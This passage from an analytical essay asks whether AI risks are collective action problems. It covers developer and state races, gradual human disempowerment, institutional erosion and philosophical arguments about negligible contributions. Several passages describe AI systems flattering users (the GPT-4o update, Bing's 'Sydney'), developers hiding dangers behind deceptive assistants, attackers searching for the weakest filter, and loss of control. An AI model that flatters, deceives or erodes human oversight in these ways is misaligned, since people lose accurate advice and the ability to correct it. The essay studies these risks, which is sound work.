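| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The firms' incentives change at danger levels of 0.5 and 1. At 0.2, the firms have deadlock payoffs, although the paper doesn't use the term. At 0.9, they are in something like a stag hunt. At 1.2, a firm gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that always races.

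Secrecy also matters in the model, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if that delay is short enough.

Gan models three labs during a period when AI takes over more and more of AI research. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes this period earlier has a better chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. When the labs race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held them all to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

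This is a severe collective action problem. By Gan's payoff formula, each lab would do more than three times as well under the common rule as in the race. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 25 per cent rather than 75, each would still do about a fifth better. If only one lab adopted the common rule's pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve. That effect is insufficient, in the previous section's terms, but far from negligible.

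These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure real companies. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the value of arriving early so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The model therefore can't be evidence that labs race for this reason. It also gives all three labs the same view of the danger, which Karnofsky denies they have.

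### States as players

Many people who say that nobody can stop the race have countries in mind. Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. The result depends on *C*, the harm from losing control, relative to a benefit of 1 for winning safely.

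The same fear of disaster can produce three different games, depending on the size of the frontrunner's lead. Suppose that *C* is 2, the winner takes everything, and the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If they are level, the paper's formulas give a game of trust, in which they may both pause or both race. If the frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, and the frontrunner races in response. At 88 per cent, the laggard still races, but the frontrunner does better by pausing, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. Its pause cuts the chance of losing control from 15 to about 6 per cent.

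Other analysts disagree about which assumptions fit the United States and China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. It starts from the premises usually used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those premises, it says, a race would heighten the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a less hopeful game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also by a RAND author, finds that risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation once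 they are added to the model.

The rivalry between states also limits what companies can agree among themselves. Amodei argues that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI models would turn into military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and logistics. An overwhelming American lead might provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, if China believed it would soon be unable to respond. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. If Bauschard is right, the two countries may be closer to a stag hunt than Amodei's argument implies.

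### Different games for different players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Neither of the researchers' two advance predictions held up. Participants did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the private risk was higher, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Exploratory analyses suggested that their choices depended on how opponents had behaved and who was ahead. People who respond to their opponents in this way are not treating racing as the best choice whatever others do. But the participants were individuals playing a simplified game, and the researchers found this pattern only after their predictions had failed.

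The evidence leans towards a stag hunt for the few American developers at the frontier. Their leaders say they want to slow down together, and Anthropic says it would probably do so if the others verifiably did. They also compete in the same market year after year, so each has a chance to punish a rival that doesn't slow down with the rest. This holds only if they mean what they say and can check on each other. If they can't check, each is tempted to speed up in secret, and the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

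Karnofsky is probably right that deadlock describes some developers, those that think the danger is small or don't care about it. How much they matter depends on how close they are to the leaders. A developer that would race regardless can force the leaders to keep racing if it is a month behind, but may not be able to if it is two years behind. Whether deadlock describes the United States and China is an open question, because it depends on how much each government fears losing control, which the models take as given.

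The first step of the argument therefore holds for most close races. It holds even in a deadlock, where no firm would gain by slowing down alone, but in that case an agreement among the firms would not solve the problem, and someone else would have to impose a solution. It does not hold for a leader that is far enough ahead, or frightened enough, to gain by pausing whatever its rivals do.

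## Whether gradual disempowerment and institutional erosion are equilibria

A race between AI developers has few players, and they watch each other closely. Gradual disempowerment and institutional erosion would come from millions of employers, officials, teachers and users, each handing tasks to AI for their own reasons. If the outcome is an equilibrium, anyone who keeps people in charge ends up worse off, even if they fully understand the danger. But it could also be a drift that many people could resist without losing much. Few have resisted so far because they haven't noticed it or haven't organised.

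### What keeps societies serving people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the point that economies, cultures and states depend on human participation. People also steer these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter more than this open steering, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it end.

In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their labour. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse orders. Culture has a similar limit, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.

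AI could end institutions' dependence on people. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and governments would rely on taxes on AI profits. Automated police would not refuse orders, and AI systems could sustain an ideology no matter how badly its human followers fared. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

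The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which get their revenue mainly from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Apparently, institutions that people built while the state depended on its citizens can survive at least some loss of that dependence.

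### How competition would remove people

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to penalise companies that insist on strict human oversight, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Suppose, for example, that an insurer uses AI to settle claims and pays clerks £3 a claim to check its decisions. The AI gets one claim in 20 wrong, each mistake would cost the insurer £100, and the clerks catch every one. They prevent an average loss of £5 a claim, so the insurer keeps them. Once the AI gets only one claim in 50 wrong, the clerks prevent an average loss of only £2 a claim, and the insurer gains £1 a claim by letting them go. A rival that keeps its clerks must then charge more or earn less.

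At first, the insurer's best response was to employ the clerks, but when the AI improved, its best response was to dismiss them. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be a series of equilibria, each with fewer people in charge than the one before. Every step might be sensible in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that reasonable individual decisions could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. The insurer doesn't account for the value to everyone else of having people who understand how it settles claims and can object.

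Some of the pressure comes from rules that a legislature could change. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, while AI has few equivalent costs. If a tax or legal duty made unchecked decisions £1 a claim more expensive, keeping the clerks would cost the insurer the same as dismissing them, and a larger increase would save their jobs.

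Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and that employers will stop paying for the training. Soon there may be few competent people left to keep in the loop. This part of the process resembles the stag hunt from the first section. Training is worthwhile if employers will hire, and employers can hire only if people have trained, so a profession could disappear sooner if enough people believe it has no future.

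States face a choice like the insurer's. A country that kept people in charge of its army and economy could fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the states whose people had the least power would then have the strongest economies. They think limits on AI's influence would need international coordination and would probably be mostly stopgaps.

### How losses in one system affect the others

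Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the economy, culture and the state to correct each other only moves the problem from one to another. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax AI's owners and give everyone an income. But people who used to pay for the state would then depend on it for income, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their work. If the state also regulated AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it would gain influence over what they thought.

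Those with power in one system can also deliberately use it to gain influence in another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. Future profits already give AI companies a reason to resist some regulation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such incentives to strengthen as the companies grow.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like some other forecasters of gradual decline, describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people would organise for and against AI long before the process was complete, and the resulting conflicts could slow, divert or reverse it.

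The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they explain why they might fail. But they don't estimate the strength of the resistance or of the pressure against it. Jedlička doesn't either, and he offers his historical comparisons mainly as a guide to what might happen. Without such estimates, we can infer from a feedback loop that a process could speed up, but not that nobody would gain by opposing it.

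### Whether loyal AI would protect people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough. In the example above, the insurer's AI settles claims as the insurer wants. The harm comes when thousands of such systems replace the people whose participation kept the economy responsive to human needs.

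Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment could cause an existential catastrophe if developers learned to make AI that reliably served its user at little extra cost. Each person could then have an AI representative that invested their savings and warned them of trouble. Leaders could ask their AI whether a way of running their company or country would leave them powerless, and would choose another if so. Greenblatt thinks shareholders, directors and officials would hold on to power out of self-interest, so his argument doesn't rely on people cooperating. He also thinks keeping everyone else alive would be cheap, since he estimates that feeding all of humanity currently costs about 1 per cent of GDP. He accepts that power might become extremely unequal and that many people could die in conflicts along the way.

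One of the paper's authors replied that competition operates on so many levels that even people with loyal AIs might fail to stop a race to the bottom. The author conceded that things may go well if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, people could see the outcome coming and still fail to prevent it. Good advice does not remove a collective action problem. If half of the companies in an industry let their AIs negotiate a treaty to keep people in charge and the other half refused, the companies that signed would still face rivals with lower costs.

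Critics of Greenblatt's view also argued that an organisation whose AIs can simulate a meeting in seconds would suffer badly if it waited days for people to reach an informed decision. Greenblatt answered that people needn't approve each decision, because they could let a loyal AI run the company and still decide how to spend the profits. This is a good answer for the owners, but it does little for workers who own no shares.

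Much of the dispute is about whom the AIs would serve. Kulveit and colleagues claim that it is not enough for AI to follow its designers' intentions, and many designers will build AI for companies and governments. Greenblatt makes the stronger assumption that AI serves individual people. Both could be right, in which case the outcome would depend partly on which kind of AI developers chose to sell.

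### Whether a slow process leaves time to respond

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could concentrate power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the slowness of the process would make it easier to counter. An AI takeover or AI-assisted coup may be too late to stop by the time it is apparent. People could better understand a gradual loss of influence as it unfolded, and could use powerful AI to help them respond. They would also have a very strong reason to act if everyone stood to lose everything. Davidson thinks this favours leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

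Davidson also thinks few people would need to coordinate. A small number of countries and companies lead in AI, and by his count dozens of people control them. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that, if developers solve alignment, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few people, or as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

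Extra time is useful only while people can still act on what they learn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that some of those means could disappear early. For example, a state with automated surveillance and police could predict protests and stop them before they pressure the government.

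Davidson and Kulveit disagree most concretely about money. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI systems do earn money, people can tax it at more than 50 per cent. Kulveit answered in a comment on the essay that both solutions depend on the state to enforce property rights and collect taxes. Davidson replied that people already depend on the state for this. They do, but the state today also depends on people, and AI might end that dependence.

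Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership would continue to confer real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has little say in spending it. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose this power smoothly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and Parliament later overthrew James II. The example supports Kulveit's point that titles can outlast power, but it also suggests that people with real power notice when they are losing it and fight back.

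Kulveit's answer to Davidson is stronger on who controls a government's AI. If the systems serve the state as an institution, the people at the top may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve one person, such as a president, they turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals, and the exchange did not settle the matter.

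Whether this is a collective action problem depends on how it affects company owners and heads of state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they eventually lose power along with everyone else, so they would all be better off if they all held back. Davidson argues that they gain. If he is right, they are closer to the deadlock described in the previous section, and the harm would fall on everyone else, who would have to stop it through elections, courts, unions or protest while those still worked.

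### How AI could erode institutions

People might respond through courts, universities and newspapers, among other means. Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to destroy such institutions, and their explanation relies less on competition than Kulveit and colleagues' does. Hartzog and Silbey define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law or education, which particular courts and schools put into practice.

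One argument that AI erodes institutional expertise is based on how staff learn. Experienced employees pass their knowledge on to successors, who adapt it to new circumstances. If AI does the work instead, the successors learn less, and the institution gradually loses the ability to judge the AI's output. When the AI makes mistakes, somebody has to spend time finding and correcting them, or the public suffers.

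AI can also hide the rules by which an institution makes decisions. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of a health insurer that uses an AI filter to choose which bills to pay. The patient probably learns only that the treatment costs more, not whether there was a good reason. Staff who once applied the rule might have questioned it or made an exception. In Hartzog and Silbey's view, the institution has delegated an important moral choice to the AI's developer.

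Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. A chatbot that flatters its users gives them less practice at handling disagreement, and institutions need people who can disagree and still work together. In a survey they cite, about half of the workers who received careless AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less capable afterwards, and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. The survey recorded opinions of colleagues, so it is only indirect evidence about the health of institutions.

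Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, says Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, according to the abstract of his response quoted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, for instance, so their alternative to imperfect AI advice may be no advice. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both articles for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, finds this objection somewhat beside the point but agrees that the decay began before AI. He compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house that is already on fire. If he is right, removing AI would slow the decay but not stop it.

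### Equilibrium or drift

Hartzog and Silbey mention financial pressure, but much of their explanation is about temptation. Vendors offer their products cheaply to win customers quickly, and busy people take shortcuts. Hartzog and Silbey report that California's state bar used AI to write some of the questions in its licensing exam. The bar would have spent more time writing those questions itself, but no rival would have driven it out of business. This looks like drift, which an institution could stop if it noticed the problem.

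Some institutions have resisted a technology company's terms before. Hartzog and Silbey recount that when commercial legal databases offered law schools a discount for training students on their platforms, law schools responded by building free public databases of legal information. Cornell has one, and there are others in Australia, Hong Kong and Britain. The schools could build their alternative from public legal materials, whereas building an alternative to a frontier AI model is much harder. Still, they acted without waiting for an international agreement, and people outside the schools now use the databases too.

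Newspapers have had a harder time keeping out new technology. Horwitz recalls that typesetters went on strike against the change to computers. The strike failed to stop it, but helped put four newspapers out of business, including the *New York Herald Tribune*. Unlike a state bar, a newspaper can lose its readers and advertisers to a cheaper rival. If AI lets one newspaper cover the same stories with half the staff, another that refuses to use it may close before it can prove that its journalism is better.

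The first step of the argument is therefore strongest where organisations have to compete on cost or speed and nobody else pays for the benefits of keeping people involved. This describes many companies, some newspapers and perhaps armies. The step is weak for courts, licensing bodies and many schools, which have more freedom to refuse. Hartzog and Silbey suggest starting with schools and local government, and want outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance. Their advice would make little sense if every institution that held back was bound to lose.

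Even among companies, today's equilibrium depends on laws, prices and the quality of AI, all of which can change. No one has shown that legislators will keep the rules that make it cheaper to replace people. For now, gradual disempowerment is a plausible path through a series of equilibria, and we don't know whether anyone will change the incentives along the way.

### Few suppliers, many adopters

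So far the players have been adopters, the organisations and people that decide whether to use AI. An insurer that keeps its clerks changes only its own operations. A developer supplies many adopters at once, so a change to its model's default behaviour affects every customer who keeps the default.

| System | Who adopts AI | Choices a developer makes |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Companies that compete on cost and speed | Whether its agents explain their decisions and ask for approval |
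| **Culture** | Users, publishers and social media companies | How much a model flatters people, and whether it offers one view or several |
| **State** | Governments, police forces and armies | Which uses it sells to, and which orders its models refuse |
| **Civic institutions** | Courts, schools and newspapers | Whether staff can see and change the rules that a model applies |

These choices address only part of the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream of the developer, as society integrates AI and ensures that people can meet their needs. A default setting can preserve a clerk's right to question a decision, but it can't make the insurer keep employing the clerk if the insurer no longer wants the question asked.

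A developer may have more influence early on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that before people compete directly with autonomous AI agents, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. During that period, people would still exercise much of their influence with an assistant's help. An assistant that explains the options and their drawbacks leaves its user better able to object than one that only reports what it has done. A developer could also try to build the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose, which would represent people's interests faithfully while keeping up with the competition.

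Developers play a central role in Davidson's attempt to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. In his scenario, about 20 companies build frontier AI and hundreds of others adapt it for particular markets. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Developers gradually stop offering truthful AI on some subjects because its answers make them look bad, and eventually they deceive even themselves about what they are selling. No AI warns anyone when disaster approaches. In a version where alignment is solved, the developers could have built truthful AI but chose not to.

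Davidson finds this story coherent but unlikely, partly because employees would want truthful AI for themselves. In his scenario, one developer that kept selling truthful AI could not prevent the outcome alone, because people who disliked its warnings would treat them as attacks. But its customers, and anyone willing to listen to them, would at least be warned.

The case for a single developer's influence is clearest in DeepMind's example, from the second section, of everyone relying on the same assistant for moral decisions. The danger is greatest when one company dominates, but that company also has the most power to reduce it. If one assistant advised 90 per cent of people, its developer could change the advice they all received. If ten assistants each advised a tenth of people but all gave the same advice, the public's values might converge just as much, but each developer could change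 the advice only for its own tenth.

Similar behaviour can spread between suppliers without any agreement. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent this. The harm was small, but one company's product had affected how its competitors' models behaved, and each competitor had to correct its own.

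In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It withdrew the update within days and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' preferences had helped to cause the flattery, as in Davidson's scenario, but one company could introduce and remove it without waiting for its rivals or for a law.

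That episode shows a developer's reach, but not how much its users changed. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that, after ChatGPT's release, speakers more often used words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous". This is a measurable change in how people express themselves, and its likely source is one company's product. Some speakers may have been reading out text drafted by a chatbot, however, and a few fashionable words do little harm. The shift in vocabulary also doesn't establish that people's moral or political views are shifting.

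## When one firm's contribution to a shared harm is negligible

Step 3 of the argument says that one firm's technical choices barely affect a structural risk. But if one company's chatbot can change how academics around the world talk, that company's influence does not seem negligible. Rivals' reactions could cancel or multiply the effect of a firm's choices, but we can assume for now, as step 2 does, that rivals carry on as before. The effect then depends on how much of the harm comes from that firm and how different firms' contributions combine.

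*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, says that many of them require coordinated responses that no actor can implement alone. This means that one firm's effort is insufficient, which is a weaker claim than step 3. Philosophers have argued about the stronger claim for decades, mostly using examples with far more people than there are AI companies.

### Harmless torturers and Sunday drivers

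In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he did before.

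Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Pain may get slightly worse without the victim noticing, in which case each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people and does as much harm in total as before. Or each may act wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. To test these explanations separately, Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer turns up, and natural causes have already given the victims as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would. If he presses his button, he has the usual tiny effect but belongs to no group. Parfit is inclined to think that this is wrong too, but since many people disagree, he prefers to base his argument on what groups do together.

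The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes the opposite view of climate change. *It's Not My Fault* (2005) argues that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. His example is a Sunday drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause climate change. But as Fanciullo points out in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Sinnott-Armstrong still holds governments responsible for making a difference. His position is much like steps 3 and 4, with a motorist in place of an AI developer.

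A large developer differs from a motorist because it chooses a default that affects everyone who uses its model. The users are closer to Parfit's harmless torturers, since each adds very little. If one torturer controlled 400 of the thousand buttons and stopped pressing them, each switch would turn 600 times instead of a thousand, and the victims would surely feel the difference.

Parfit also warns against ignoring tiny chances that people take very often. If each reactor component had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, then with many reactors and many such components, there would soon be a catastrophe. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million conversations would give a hundred such answers a day if it had a hundred million daily conversations.

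### Thresholds and buffers

Some harms occur only when enough people contribute. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens a factory farm raises. But a shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of changing that number by 25, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. The expected effect would be the same with crates of 100, because the chance would be 1 in 100 and the difference would be 100 chickens.

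Kagan's calculation assumes that the shopper has no special information. If she knows that the shop will sell exactly 66 chickens to other people, she can buy the 67th without any effect, because the butcher will order two crates either way.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know enough to make Kagan's calculation wrong. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so the expected effect is one shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history knows he has almost no chance of selling exactly 18,001. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected effect is 0.000005 of a shirt.

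Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain similar buffers, and that these can be quite small as long as they are reliable. Norcross, who defends the same kind of calculation as Kagan, replies that such attacks fail. Both sides multiply the size of an effect by its probability, so their dispute is largely about how supply chains work. Budolfson is right that nobody can settle it without examining actual supply chains, and Kagan concedes this in his proviso.

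Buffers give less protection against large actors. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post on this debate, discusses how many people would have to change their behaviour to breach a buffer. In Richard's case, a single customer who ordered 4,500 shirts for a conference would be enough, because sales would certainly pass 18,000 and he would print 5,000 more.

An AI developer can be that kind of customer. Suppose a court checks every AI-drafted filing for invented citations when it receives 10,000 or fewer a month, but checks none when it receives more. It now receives 12,000. One litigant who decides to write his own filing won't bring the checks back. But suppose one developer's model drafts 40 per cent of these filings, or 4,800, and the developer halves that number by having the model refuse to finish a document whose citations it can't verify. The court then receives 9,600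 and resumes checking. If the court had been receiving 20,000, the same policy would have left it with 16,000, and it still wouldn't check any. So a large developer can also fall short of a threshold, and it needs some idea of how far away the threshold is.

A developer's size doesn't matter if something else determines the outcome. Budolfson notes that American ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of demand. Similarly, wages and error rates may determine whether an insurer keeps the clerks who check its AI's decisions, no matter how many insurers a developer supplies.

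### Helping without making a difference

A developer with 1 per cent of the market may be in the motorist's position. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, accepts that some acts have no chance of making a difference, or a chance too small to matter in practice, but denies that this makes them useless. She uses another of Parfit's examples, in which thousands of people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will share out the water among an equal number of men suffering from thirst in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop more, which he won't notice, but Nefsky thinks that pouring it in can still help.

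According to Fanciullo, an act that could be part of what causes an outcome can help if, when someone does it, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way. Pouring in a pint meets this test because the men may stay thirsty for lack of water, but paying a parking meter for hours when parking is free does not, because nobody will get a ticket for failing to pay.

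Fanciullo objects that the test is too permissive. If the other donors were replaced by one machine that would pour in either 9,999 pints or nothing, adding a pint would seem pointless, although the men might still go thirsty for lack of water. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so there is no shortage of *acts*. But the donors could instead be replaced by 9,999 machines, each as likely as a person to contribute its pint. It is hard to see why adding a pint should help if the others come from people but not if they come from machines.

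If Nefsky is right, a small developer has a reason to make its product safer even when nobody could detect the result. This weakens the inference from step 3 to step 4, but step 3 could still be true of that developer, because her view doesn't make anyone's contribution larger. She also thinks the obligation is to do one's part often enough, not on every occasion, so she agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a particular Sunday drive isn't wrong. For a company, this suggests looking at its products over several years instead of at a single release.

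Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that the value of showing concern isn't enough to explain why someone should contribute. Someone who only wanted to show solidarity with the thirsty men could hold up a banner instead of giving them water. A developer that signs a letter about the loss of human influence but doesn't change its product has done much the same, unless the letter helps bring about a rule.

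### When one member gains enough to act alone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people will not act for their common interest without coercion or some other special incentive, "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small" (quoted in Ostrom, *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*). In what Olson called a "latent" group, any member could withhold a contribution without noticeable effect, according to Wikisum's *Olson*. At the other extreme, a member of a "privileged" group would gain enough from the shared good to justify providing it alone.

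AI developers may sometimes be a privileged group, unlike motorists, who are a latent one. In an industry of six developers, one might have 40 per cent of all AI use and the other five 12 per cent each. If a new defence against a common kind of attack saved the industry £100 million, divided in proportion to use, the large firm would save £40 million and each of the others £12 million. If the defence cost £30 million to develop, the large firm would gain £10 million by paying for all of it. Doing without the defence is therefore not an equilibrium, so step 1 of the argument is false in this case.

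If the defence costs £60 million, no firm will pay for it alone. But the large firm and two of the others would save £64 million between them, so the three could gain by sharing the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says more generally that part of a group may benefit even if only its own members contribute, but that this smaller group has its own collective action problem, which resentment of the free riders may make worse.

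These sums include only what the firms save. If the defence also spared the public £1 billion in losses, it would be worth building even if it cost far more than £60 million, but the firms' incentives would not change. A privileged group is therefore most likely to supply protection against harms that cost the developers money, such as attacks on their own systems. The gradual loss of human influence may cost them very little for a long time, and could even be profitable.

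### Three ways in which efforts combine

Olson's categories concern what a firm gains by acting, but how much good the firm does depends on how its effort combines with everyone else's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three rules, under which the result depends on the sum of all efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the total work builders put into one wall, on the height of that wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the tallest.

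Suppose the six developers handle 100 million conversations a day, and each firm's model does some harm in 10 of every million conversations. One firm then halves its rate while the other firms' rates stay the same.

| How efforts combine | The firm with 40% of use halves its rate | A firm with 12% of use halves its rate |
|---|---|---|
| **They add up** | Harm falls by 20% | Harm falls by 6% |
| **The least careful firm sets the risk** | No change | No change |
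| **The best effort protects everyone** | Harm falls by 50% | Harm falls by 50% |

In the first row, the large firm accounts for 400 of the 1,000 harmful conversations a day, so halving its rate removes 200. The reduction depends on the firm's share of the harm, which equals its share of use only because all the rates start out equal. If the large firm's rate were already 4 per million and the others' were 14, there would still be 1,000 harmful conversations a day, but the large firm would account for only 160. Halving its rate would then cut the total by 8 per cent.

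The forty per cent figure is invented, and the relevant share depends on the harm. For flattery, it might be a firm's share of conversations, and for the replacement of clerks, its share of automated decisions. In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, about one in sixteen people worldwide. That isn't a market share, because it doesn't measure how much people used ChatGPT or its rivals, but no motorist has influence on anything like that scale.

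The second row fits an attacker who wants help with a weapon and tries every model until one provides it. Suppose the six firms' filters fail against this attacker 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20 per cent of the time, and the attacker knows which is worst. If the best firm halves its failure rate to 2 per cent, the attacker still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, whatever that firm's market share. If the worst firm halves its rate to 10 per cent, the attacker switches to the firm with the 12 per cent rate. Varian shows that weakest-link systems tend to become less reliable as more people take part, and each new developer similarly adds another chance that some filter will be very weak.

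By contrast, people who want help with a letter don't look for the model that will most damage their writing skills, so harm from ordinary use is more likely to add up across developers.

In the third row, one firm's work protects everyone. If a developer finds a flaw in software that most of the world uses and publishes a fix, then once the software's maintainers install it, it stops attacks whichever company's model the attackers use. A published method for training safer models comes close, but it protects a rival's users only if the rival adopts it.

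Firms have the weakest incentives where one of them could do the most. Under a best-shot rule, where the best effort protects everyone, each firm can wait for another to make it. Firms have more reason to contribute under a weakest-link rule, where the weakest effort sets the result, because a firm that does less than the others also reduces its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules with players moving in turn. As theory predicted, free riding was greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule.

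### Which rule fits which risk

In an AI race, the pace of the frontier depends mostly on the fastest developer, so restraint follows something like the weakest-link rule, and a pause by the firm in third place may hardly slow the frontier. Accident risk follows a different rule if a catastrophe at any laboratory harms everyone, as in Gan's model. Suppose one laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and another has an independent 30 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37 per cent. If the safer laboratory halves its risk, the total falls to 33.5 per cent. If the riskier one does so instead, the total falls to 23.5 per cent. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, uses the term "weaker-link" for intermediate cases like this, in which the riskier firm matters more but the safer one still has an effect.

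Gradual disempowerment would mostly build up from many separate decisions to hand work to AI. A developer with 40 per cent of the relevant use could affect a large part of the total, but only to the extent that its product influences each decision. There may also be thresholds. For example, the influence that workers have through strikes could disappear quite suddenly once AI does enough of the work. A 20 per cent reduction in the work handed over might preserve that influence near the threshold but achieve nothing well past it.

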